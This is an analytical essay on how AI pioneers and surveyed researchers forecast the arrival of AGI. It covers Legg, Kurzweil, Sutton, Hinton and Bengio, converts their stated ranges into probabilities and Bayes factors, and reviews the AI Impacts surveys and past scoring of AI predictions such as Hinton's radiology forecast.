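Legg explained his date to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, in October 2023. He said he had formed his view around 2001, after Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. That growth would make algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable, and better algorithms would in turn attract more investment in computing power and data. He calculated that during the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to unlock AGI eventually. He told Patel that the field had now reached this "first unlocking step".

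Legg's account is tidy, and he gave it knowing how things had turned out by 2023. Fortune (2025) likewise wrote that he had given 2028 as his median "for decades", although the record starts in 2009. But some older evidence supports him. In the 2009 post that Al Fin quoted, Legg guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and several related methods would produce generative models powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI. In his 2008 thesis, he had also suggested measuring a machine's intelligence by how well it filled in missing words, which is close to how developers later trained large language models.

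Legg's shorter-term milestones arrived later than he predicted. In 2009 he expected computers that performed 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard benchmark did so in 2022. In December 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could handle text, images, games and robot control, came fairly close in 2022. Misses of two or three years are small for forecasts made a decade ahead. Still, Legg kept his final date, though these delays might have led another forecaster to move it.

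He must have taken GPT-4 and its rivals into account, because he told Patel that "something fundamental has changed" and that he saw no big obstacles left. He still thought the models lacked episodic memory (the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it) and would need to search through possibilities to do truly creative work. So he had most likely expected progress like this, though not by this exact route.

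Legg's forecast is also fairly specific about what counts as AGI. He defines it as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he proposed testing a system on thousands of such tasks, then giving a team a month or two to look for one it fails. The system would pass if the team found none.

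In the same interview he called this threshold "minimal AGI" and distinguished it from "full AGI", which would also match the most extraordinary human achievements, such as new theories in physics. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

This distinction largely removes an apparent disagreement between DeepMind's founders. Hassabis requires AGI to be capable of what Einstein did, so his date should be compared with Legg's date for full AGI. In December 2025, Hassabis said AGI was five to 10 years away, or between December 2030 and December 2035. Comparing that range with Legg's 2028 would make Legg seem the more optimistic of the two, although they expected much the same thing.

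Legg told TIME in September 2023 that Hinton and Bengio had both thought his prediction "pretty crazy" and no longer did. His account fits what they had said before 2023. They had not necessarily adopted his date, since 2028 was the early end of the range they both gave.

### Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton

IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain for its 2017 article *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. Kurzweil answered that by 2029 computers would match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people were still ahead. In 2018 he gave Ford 2029 as his date for AGI. He kept that date in his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), published after GPT-4's release.

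Kurzweil extrapolates from the exponential growth of computing, so he had reason to see GPT-4 as progress on schedule. But his consistency is less informative than Legg's, because he gave a single year with no probability attached, and nothing that happened in 2023 could have shown that 2029 was wrong. He had also been known for that date for years, so changing it would have been awkward.

Brooks wrote in 2019 that Kurzweil used to predict a singularity for 2029, with machines improving themselves exponentially. If so, Kurzweil kept the year but made his prediction less ambitious. However, Kurzweil's 2005 book dated the singularity to 2045, so Brooks may have confused the two predictions.

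Legg's date is also less independent of Kurzweil's than it looks. Legg took his main premises from Kurzweil's book, and Hassabis says that he and Legg together made the 2010 extrapolation behind DeepMind's 20-year plan. The dates 2028, 2029 and 2030 therefore rest partly on the same argument about computing power, which Legg got from Kurzweil and Hassabis got from Legg. If the argument is right, it supports all three dates, but their agreement is little evidence that it is right.

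Sutton made a similar argument but spread his probability more widely. In the slides for his 2015 talk *Creating Human-level AI*, he gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never. That leaves 25% for the 2030s and 40% for after 2040.

The 10% seems to be mostly the chance that humanity destroys itself first, which Legg had excluded. Removing it makes the two forecasts easier to compare and raises Sutton's probabilities to 28% by 2030 and 56% by 2040. His median is then around 2038, ten years after Legg's.

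AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* attributes Sutton's forecast largely to hardware extrapolation, but he also had an argument about software. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, language processing and image recognition had thought human ideas were the key, but each time large amounts of search, data or training had mattered more. GPT-4 is a good example of what he meant. However, his own plan for reaching human-level AI was to have robots learn by predicting and controlling what they sensed, whereas GPT-4 had learned mostly from what people had written.

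On one of his slides, he extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that a computer would be world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. His method gave a date that was far too late because the trend came from programs that did not use the deep networks behind AlphaGo.

The slides show what Sutton expected eight years before GPT-4, but not how he responded to it. They also show why some researchers had no dramatic change to announce in 2023. Someone who already gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 could raise that to 35% or 40% and feel he had hardly changed his mind. Hinton had told Bostrom "no sooner than 2070" in the year of Sutton's talk, so his estimate had much further to move.

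### Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rodney Brooks

In 2017, Schmidhuber told IEEE Spectrum that cheap devices with the raw computing power of a human brain would arrive "soon". He reasoned that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years and had become about 10^15 times cheaper since the first working program-controlled computer, which performed about one operation per second.

His own numbers give a rough date for "soon". He thought that 10 billion brains together could perform at most 10^30 operations a second, or 10^20 each. That was 100,000 times what the price of that first computer would buy in 2017. At his rate, closing the gap would take 25 years, until 2042. But his figure for the brain was an upper limit, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, answering the same questions, put the cortex at 10^16 to 10^18. With Bostrom's figures, the wait would be 5 to 15 years. "Soon" could therefore mean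 any time from 2022 to 2042, not counting any extra time needed to develop the software.

In 2018 Schmidhuber reportedly said about 30 years, which points to 2048. That date can be compared with a later one, whereas he could have repeated "soon" after GPT-4 whether he had shortened his forecast by 20 years or never reconsidered it.

Brooks gave the most distant dates of the five. When IEEE Spectrum asked him the same question, he rewrote it to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". He answered that they would take well over 100 years, and perhaps many hundreds. He thought machines with the intelligence and consciousness of a dog might take 50 to 100 years.

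Brooks had moved away from his date of 2200 before GPT-4, though people often cite it as a late date that held. He gave Ford that date in 2018 and was using 2300 in his talks by May 2019. He could add a century so casually because he used both years to say that AGI is much too far away to plan for. Both also fit his 2017 answer of "well over 100 years".

Brooks argued that AGI would come late because it should be able to drive a car as well as a person can, and so can't arrive before fully autonomous driving. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, until sometime between 2049 and 2069. Brooks considered driving a very low bar for AGI, so he concluded that AGI must be a good deal further off.

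The first step is sound if AGI includes the ability to drive. But Urmson was estimating how long engineers would need to deploy driverless cars by ordinary means. If someone built AGI by another route in 2035, it could learn to drive, and driverless cars would arrive sooner than he estimated. The argument also gives a date of 2069 at the latest, which is 30 years before the average guess in Ford's book, a figure Brooks called wildly optimistic. The remaining years to 2200 or 2300 come from Brooks's sense of how much harder everything else would be.

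Brooks's reasoning explains why GPT-4 need not have impressed him. The model could write essays and pass exams, but neither has much to do with unexpected events on a road or with consciousness, so someone could take GPT-4 into account and still hold to 2200 on these grounds. Driverless taxis are more relevant. In 2019 Brooks pointed out that none operated on public roads without a human safety driver, and Waymo has since opened a service without safety drivers to the public in several American cities. He could reply that it runs only in chosen areas, whereas his argument was about cars that can go anywhere a person can drive.

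### Who gets remembered

Journalists now quote Legg's 2011 forecast because GPT-4 made it look plausible. If progress had stalled in 2015, they might instead be quoting someone who had forecast 2060. Legg was one of many people who answered the same questions in a series of interviews. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarises their answers as a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Legg's dates were seven years earlier for the first two probabilities and 20 years earlier for the third.

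Early forecasts that failed attract less attention. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a date of 2010 that the roboticist Hans Moravec gave in 1988. Sutton's 2015 slides used a graph by Moravec to show the growth of computing power, so Sutton's forecast of 2040 draws on the same kind of evidence as Moravec's failed forecast. Judging hardware extrapolation only by Legg and Kurzweil leaves out Moravec, who was one of the first to use it.

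With enough forecasts, someone will be close to any outcome. The ten people who gave forecasts in IEEE Spectrum included Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted two to four centuries unless someone managed to copy the brain in software. The psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that in 20 to 50 years machines could read and reason about new situations as fluently as people.

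A lucky forecast can easily be mistaken for foresight. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 people in AI and computer science about human-level AI. *AI Timeline Surveys*, by AI Impacts, gives their median answer as 50 years, which points to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the answers were spread fairly evenly among the three choices of 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, so the match is not good evidence that the group foresaw ChatGPT.

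The selection of people who get asked is also biased. AI Impacts warns that several early surveys probably had too many participants who were unusually optimistic about AI. At a 2009 AGI conference, 21 people gave 2040 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely, while a poll at AI@50, a more general AI conference in 2006, had a median after 2056. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to attend conferences about it and to start companies to build it. Legg did both before most researchers took the subject seriously, so his early date helps explain why he became prominent enough to quote.

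Legg stated probabilities, explained his reasoning and committed his career to the idea before anyone knew how it would turn out. That is much more than picking a year for a survey, so his forecast shouldn't be dismissed as a lucky guess. But he is one person, and people singled out his forecast partly because of what happened later. A fairer comparison would follow everyone who gave a date in, say, 2011. It would also include prominent deep learning researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean, whether or not their early dates now look good.

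## How the statements compare once put on one scale

In 2023, five of these researchers gave a date for AGI or human-level AI, or ruled one out. The table compares these statements with their earlier dates, using the tweet for Hinton and the August essay for Bengio.

| Researcher | Recorded before 2023 | Remembered later | Said in 2023 | Event | Coverage | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
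| Hinton | Not before 2070 (2015); 10 to 100 years (2018) | 20 to 50 years; 30 to 50 years or longer | 5 to 20 years | AI smarter than a person | Not stated | 2028 to 2043 |
| Bengio | Could be 10 years or 100 (2019) | 20 to 100 years; decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | AI that equals people at most cognitive tasks | 90% | 2028 to 2043 |
| Hassabis | None known | About 20 years, counted from 2010 | A few years, maybe within a decade | Human-level cognition | Not stated | 2026 to 2033 |
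| LeCun | 50 years or 100 (2018) | None | Not in the next 5 years | AGI | Not stated | After 2028 |
| Legg | 90% interval 2018 to 2036 (2009); 50% by 2028 (2011) | Same view since about 2001 | 50% chance by 2028 | AI that can do typical human cognitive tasks | 50% by the date given | By 2028 |

Hinton and Bengio gave the same range for different events. Hinton answered a question about AI smarter than a human, while Bengio meant AI that equals people at most cognitive tasks, which should come first. Hassabis required AGI to do everything the human mind can do, and Legg required only what people can typically do. Their dates should therefore have differed even if all four had the same beliefs about the technology.

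Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Experts have little room to argue about what counts as a solution, yet a quarter of those surveyed put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

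The coverage column matters just as much, but only Bengio and Legg gave a value for it. LeCun and Legg had put their earlier dates on record, while estimates of how far Hinton and Bengio moved rely on their memories. Bengio's wording has also remained vague. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", which may describe the field's view as much as his own.

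Several of these statements can be compared by the chance each speaker gave to AGI arriving within the next 20 years. Bengio's August range gives this figure almost directly, while Hinton's statement takes more work to convert. Bengio left a 10% chance that AGI would arrive outside his range, and if half of that lay beyond the far end, he gave a 95% chance of arrival within 20 years.

### Converting Hinton's ranges

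To turn a range into a probability for another date, we need a curve that spreads the probability over the years. A lognormal curve, the kind Legg used in 2011, is a common choice for waiting times. It is a bell curve on a scale of ratios, so arrival in half the median time or less is as likely as arrival in double the median time or more. It gives no probability to negative times.

Two numbers fix the curve: the median m, in years from the day of the forecast, and the spread σ. The chance of arrival within t years is

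P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Hinton told The New York Times that his earlier estimate had been 30 to 50 years. If he thought a time below 30 years was as likely as one above 50, his median is the geometric mean of the two, √(30 × 50), or 38.7 years. The spread depends on how likely he thought the range was to contain the true time, which he never said.

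- At 80% coverage, 10% of the probability lies below 30 years. The 10% point of a standard bell curve is 1.28 below its centre, so σ = ln(50/30) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.199.
- At 50% coverage, 25% lies below 30 years, the corresponding point is 0.674, and σ = ln(50/30) / (2 × 0.674) = 0.379.

Hinton's old range implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of arrival within 20 years using the first spread, or 1 in 25 using the second. Both figures come from dividing ln(20/38.7), which is −0.661, by the spread. The first result is −3.32, and 0.046% of the bell curve lies below that point. The second is −1.75, with 4.0% below it.

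His new range ends at 20 years, so no curve is needed to estimate the chance of arrival within 20 years. If the range covers 80% of the probability, 10% lies beyond 20 years, which implies a 90% chance of arrival by then. If it covers 50%, the chance is 75%.

The Bayes factor measures the change as the number by which the odds were multiplied. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A move from 4.0% to 75% takes the odds from 0.042 to 3, a factor of about 70. The same calculation with the 20 to 50 years he recalled to CBS gives much smaller factors.

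| Remembered range | Coverage assumed for both ranges | Chance within 20 years, before | Chance within 20 years, after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 years | 80% | 0.05% | 90% | About 20,000 |
| 30 to 50 years | 50% | 4% | 75% | About 70 |
| 20 to 50 years | 80% | 10% | 90% | 81 |
| 20 to 50 years | 50% | 25% | 75% | 9 |

These figures are illustrations, since nothing suggests that Hinton had a lognormal curve in mind. The factor of 20,000 is especially sensitive to the choice of curve because it comes from far out in the tail, ten years before the range begins. A log-logistic curve, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails, gives 0.34% instead of 0.05% and a factor of about 2,600. At 50% coverage, the same change lowers the factor only from 70 to about 50. The factors of 81 and 9 don't depend on the curve because 20 years is an end point of both ranges.

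The calculation ignores the phrase "or even longer", which Hinton also used when speaking to The New York Times. Suppose 50 years was his median rather than the far end of his range, and he gave a 10% chance of arrival within 30 years. The median is then 11 years later, but the chance of arrival within 20 years rises to about 1%, because a curve that allows for very late dates has to be wider on the early side too. With 90% as the new probability, the factor falls from 20,000 to about 830.

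So the size of his revision depends mostly on what he didn't specify. All four rows are fair readings of things he said in the same spring, and all show a change in the same direction, but the factor in the top row is more than 2,000 times the one in the bottom row.

Even a single stated probability makes it much easier to estimate how far Bengio's view moved. His FAQ gave the old range as 20 to 100 years, without saying how likely AGI was to arrive within it. If that probability was 50%, his chance of arrival within 20 years rose from 25% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by 57. If it was 90%, the chance rose from 5% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by 361. The gap between these factors is still wide, but the larger is only about six times the smaller.

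### Whether such a jump can be rational

The Bayes factor is also the probability of the new evidence if AGI was coming within 20 years, divided by its probability if AGI was further off. Because the first probability can't exceed 1, a factor of 20,000 requires that the chance of seeing what Hinton saw in ChatGPT and GPT-4 was at most 1 in 20,000 if AGI is more than 20 years away.

That is hard to believe, because a program could write fluent essays and solve a puzzle about fading paint decades before any machine overtook people in general. A factor of 9 only requires that the chance of such a program appearing early was at most one in nine, which many people would accept. Either Hinton never held the 30-to-50-year range with close to 80% confidence, or he moved further than the evidence justified. The first is more likely, since he had given CBS a range of 20 to 50 years a few weeks earlier.

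Under probability theory, a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Suppose that in 2022 someone gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. An impressive new language model would raise his estimate to 60%, and a disappointing one would lower it to 10%. He must then think an impressive model has a one-in-five chance, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If he thinks an impressive model is more likely than that, his 20% is too low, and he should raise it without waiting for the release.

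Under the rule, large jumps are possible but rare. A forecaster who gives a claim probability p should expect to raise it to some higher probability q at most p/q of the time. For the four rows of the table, in order, a rational forecaster should have given a jump like Hinton's a chance of at most 1 in 2,000, 1 in 19, 1 in 9 and 1 in 3. People do have surprises as unlikely as the last three, so in those cases Hinton could simply have had one.

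A single observation can do this if it supports a hypothesis the forecaster had thought unlikely. Suppose he gives a 10% chance to the idea that scaling up existing networks is enough to reach human-level AI. If it is, he thinks arrival within 20 years is 80% likely, and if it isn't, only 5%. Overall he gives 12.5%. Then a model appears that reasons far better than expected, and he judges this 20 times as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. His belief in scaling goes from 10% to 69%, and his chance of arrival within 20 years goes from 12.5% to 57%. He has made no mistake in reasoning, and the change is equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 9.

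Hinton said he had come to take seriously an idea he had known for years, and Bengio said he had seen a model reason better without the ingredients he had thought necessary.

Several small moves in the same direction are more suspicious than one big jump, because a forecaster who can predict which way he will move next should have moved already. Bengio's repeated surprises before 2018 suggest that he corrected too little each time. Hassabis's 2026 forecasts, which kept getting shorter, raise the same doubt. His current date is too late if he expects his next update to move it closer again.

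But several moves in the same direction don't prove that a forecaster updated too slowly. The rule restricts what a forecaster expects beforehand, and we observe only one course of events. If language models had stalled in 2021, the same careful forecaster might have moved their date later several times in a row.

It takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster was unlucky or makes systematic errors. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

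The invented forecaster who starts at 20% shows why the test needs averages. If the new model impresses him, his forecast rises by 0.4, so his movement, which is the square of that change, is 0.16, but his uncertainty also rises, from 0.16 to 0.24. If it disappoints him, his movement is only 0.01 and his uncertainty falls by 0.07. Weighting the first outcome at one in five and the second at four in five, the average movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.04. The impressed forecaster alone would seem to have moved a lot without becoming any surer, even though he updated correctly. A group that moves too little for the certainty it gains is slow to adjust, and a group that moves too much is overreacting. Hinton and Bengio each supply only one big change, mostly from memory, so the test can't show whether either was slow before 2023 or overreacted that spring.

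### The wider field

AI Impacts has asked thousands of other researchers about the same period, in a survey it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

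| Survey | Year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the second survey, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported the result as 37 years. The third survey took place in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the second and third surveys. The field's date had hardly changed in the six years before those releases.

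AI Impacts published the latest figures in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but it had collected the answers in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The 2042 date therefore doesn't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

A shift of 13 years in one survey sounds comparable to the pioneers' revisions. In probabilities it is far smaller. The 2022 respondents together gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and the 2023 respondents gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A lognormal curve through each pair puts the chance of arrival within 20 years at 31% in 2022 and 45% in 2023. That is a Bayes factor of about 1.8, against at least 9 for Hinton. (The 2023 curve reaches 90% in 2167, and the survey's own figure was 2186, so the fit is reasonable.)

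The field's forecast moved less because it was so uncertain. Its probability was spread over two centuries, so even a year of dramatic progress shifted only a little of it. Part of that spread comes from disagreement among respondents. In the 2023 survey, about one in ten gave high-level machine intelligence at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, while nearly one in five thought the chance wouldn't reach 50% until after 2100. Hinton and Bengio were near the early end of their colleagues' range of opinion.

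The pioneers' dates were not unusual before 2023. The ranges Hinton remembered holding, counted from 2023, run from 2043 to 2073. They overlap the median of 2040 to 2050 that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports from polls in 2012 and 2013. Those polls used an easier definition, though, under which a machine only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

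### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They estimate when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% at 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in the 2023 survey, and 2098 in the latest one.

The two wordings produced dates 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. The field's date for high-level machine intelligence moved only 19 years from 2016 to 2024, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so changing the question shifted the date about three times as much as eight years of progress did.

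The gap is strange because the two definitions describe almost the same thing. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey also found this puzzling. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected people to build AI that was better at everything and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions are only about what is feasible.

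*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered the two questions, so the respondents did not contradict themselves. AI Impacts assigned participants at random, which means the two groups should have held much the same views and the difference in their answers must come from the questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its staff tested the wording by asking people to think aloud while they took the survey, so the difference isn't a product of carelessness either.

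The most likely explanation is that people answer from the examples a question brings to mind rather than from its definition. The occupations question gives them particular jobs to think about, and someone picturing a surgeon may notice obstacles they would not think of when asked about "every task". The effect had already appeared in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200.

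Even reviewers of the subject can mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence, the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. The gap looks reasonable under that definition, because automating all labour is harder than matching a typical person in most jobs, but it remains unexplained under AI Impacts' own definition.

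The wording effect casts more doubt on the survey's dates than on its trend. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so a flaw in the wording should distort every round in roughly the same way, and the dates from both versions moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. The mix of respondents has changed more than the questions have. In 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, which may account for part of that year's shift. It used the same six for the 2024 survey, so the wider pool can't explain the further five-year shift.

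The survey's dates may also be later than those of the people closest to the technology. Only 10% of the researchers contacted in 2024 replied. The authors suspect that the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave earlier dates than others and were less likely to take part.

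The 2023 survey compares with the pioneers' statements as follows. Legg's figure comes from a lognormal curve fitted to his 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and to a second-hand report that he gave an 80% chance within 13 years.

| Forecast made in 2023 | Event | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Equals people at most cognitive tasks | 95% |
| Legg | Does typical human cognitive tasks | About 90% |
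| Hinton | Smarter than a person | 75% or 90% |
| Surveyed researchers | Does every task better and more cheaply | About 45% |
| Surveyed researchers | Does every occupation better and more cheaply | About 15% |

Hassabis and LeCun are missing because neither said enough to work out a figure.

The pioneers' events are mostly easier to achieve than the survey's, which include physical work and the cost of doing it. That explains some of the gap between 95% and 45%. How much is unclear, but the bottom two rows show that a change in wording can shift an estimate by 30 percentage points while hardly changing the meaning.

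### Whether two men naming 5 to 20 years are two pieces of evidence

If two people reach the same conclusion independently, the Bayes factors for their statements multiply, but if one merely repeats the other, the repetition adds no evidence. Suppose a reader thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, which is odds of 1 to 4, and treats a statement like Hinton's as tripling the odds. If Bengio's statement is independent and gets the same weight, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 69%. If Bengio was repeating Hinton, the odds rise threefold and the probability becomes 43%.

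Hinton gave the range first, so Bengio could have borrowed it from him, but the two could also share assumptions without having spoken in 2023. TIME calls Hinton Bengio's mentor, and both had worked on the same family of methods for decades.

A more basic problem is that both men changed their minds because of the same evidence, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their agreement helps guard against a careless reading of that evidence, but not against the evidence itself being misleading. If GPT-4's fluency was a poor sign of how close human-level AI was, it could have misled them both. Readers who have already revised their own forecasts because of GPT-4 should give the two statements even less weight, since they would otherwise count the same evidence three times.

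Bengio's statement added some evidence to Hinton's because the two disagreed about whether researchers already had all the necessary ingredients. Two people who disagree about how AGI will arrive but both expect it soon are a little more persuasive than two who share one argument. Their statements together should count for more than one independent statement but much less than two, so the reader in the example should end up nearer 43% than 69%.

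The reader should also consider that Hinton and Bengio made news because they had changed their minds, and that a Turing laureate who had not would have had less to announce. LeCun, who shared their prize and had seen the same chatbots, still said in March 2024 that AGI was at least a decade away. If the reader divides his odds by three for LeCun's statement, just as he multiplied them by three for Hinton's, he ends up between 20%, where he started, and 43%.

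## How earlier AI predictions have been scored

How much weight Hinton's or Bengio's range deserves depends partly on how accurate similar forecasts have been. Few predicted AGI dates have passed, so researchers and journalists have also scored shorter-range predictions about things like medical scans, driverless taxis and video games.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AGI dates

In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. The wording varied, so Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, which he called its median. He took the midpoint of a range, the middle answer from a group of experts, and the year itself when a forecaster gave it a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or for something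 short of human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

These rules affect the results. In 2018, Hinton gave Ford a range of 10 to 100 years. The midpoint of that range is 55 years, or 2073, but on the logarithmic scale that a lognormal curve uses, the midpoint is about 32 years, or around 2050.

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of when AI would arrive with 33 by non-experts. The experts often disagreed by 50 years. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the others (39%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing distinguished the expert predictions from those by non-experts, or from those that had already proved wrong. They had expected this, because experts judge best when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast AGI get almost none.

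Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and Brooks, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups.

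| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but they are tiny. One person out of eight would produce the 13% in the fourth row. The difference also doesn't show that experts are more accurate, since AGI research attracts people who already expect AGI soon.

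AI Impacts, where Grace worked, cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same. Instead of a single median, AI Impacts recorded when each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, when it implied that AI was less likely than not, or both. The medians of those two dates were 2037 and 2033, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules.

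The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that it compares failed predictions with all predictions, not old ones with new ones. A 1970 forecast could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted AI within 42 years, so the list of failures excludes forecasts from that year with longer timelines.

The finding that predictions cluster around 20 years ahead has held up better. More than a third of the predictions in Armstrong's new figures place AI 10 to 25 years ahead, and AI Impacts found that people placed it about equally far away before and after 2000. The distance should have shrunk if forecasters were tracking a real date, but most of the predictions were made within the same 20-year period, which leaves little time for a change to show.

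AI Impacts also found that the dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are keener to publicise them. The pioneers' 2023 statements were also public, which is a reason to discount them a little.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." The New Republic quotes him as saying that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", which he called "completely obvious". He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that Bengio and Sutton were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

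Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the diagnosis of images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, and that there was still a huge shortage. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* gives a much larger rise, 55% since 2016, but only for the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, and one hospital is a poor guide to the whole profession. In November 2026, as Hinton's ten-year forecast period ended, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reported that the San Francisco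 Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians are not radiologists, so this shortage is evidence of demand for scans rather than for radiologists.

The prediction may have made the shortage worse. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. They also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. In addition, Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The radiologist John Mongan said in The Penn Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

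The technical prediction is harder to grade. It did not come true within five years, because even in 2025 most systems could look for only one finding in one type of image, and a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. Hinton expected deep learning to outperform radiologists because it would gain far more experience than any doctor, but many conditions had too few reliably labelled images for it to learn from.

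By 2026 the results were mixed. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a Spanish radiologist said AI was about as good as a general radiologist or emergency doctor at reading emergency chest and bone images, but worse than a specialist. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration were for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). But the number of devices is a misleading measure of progress if each does only one job.

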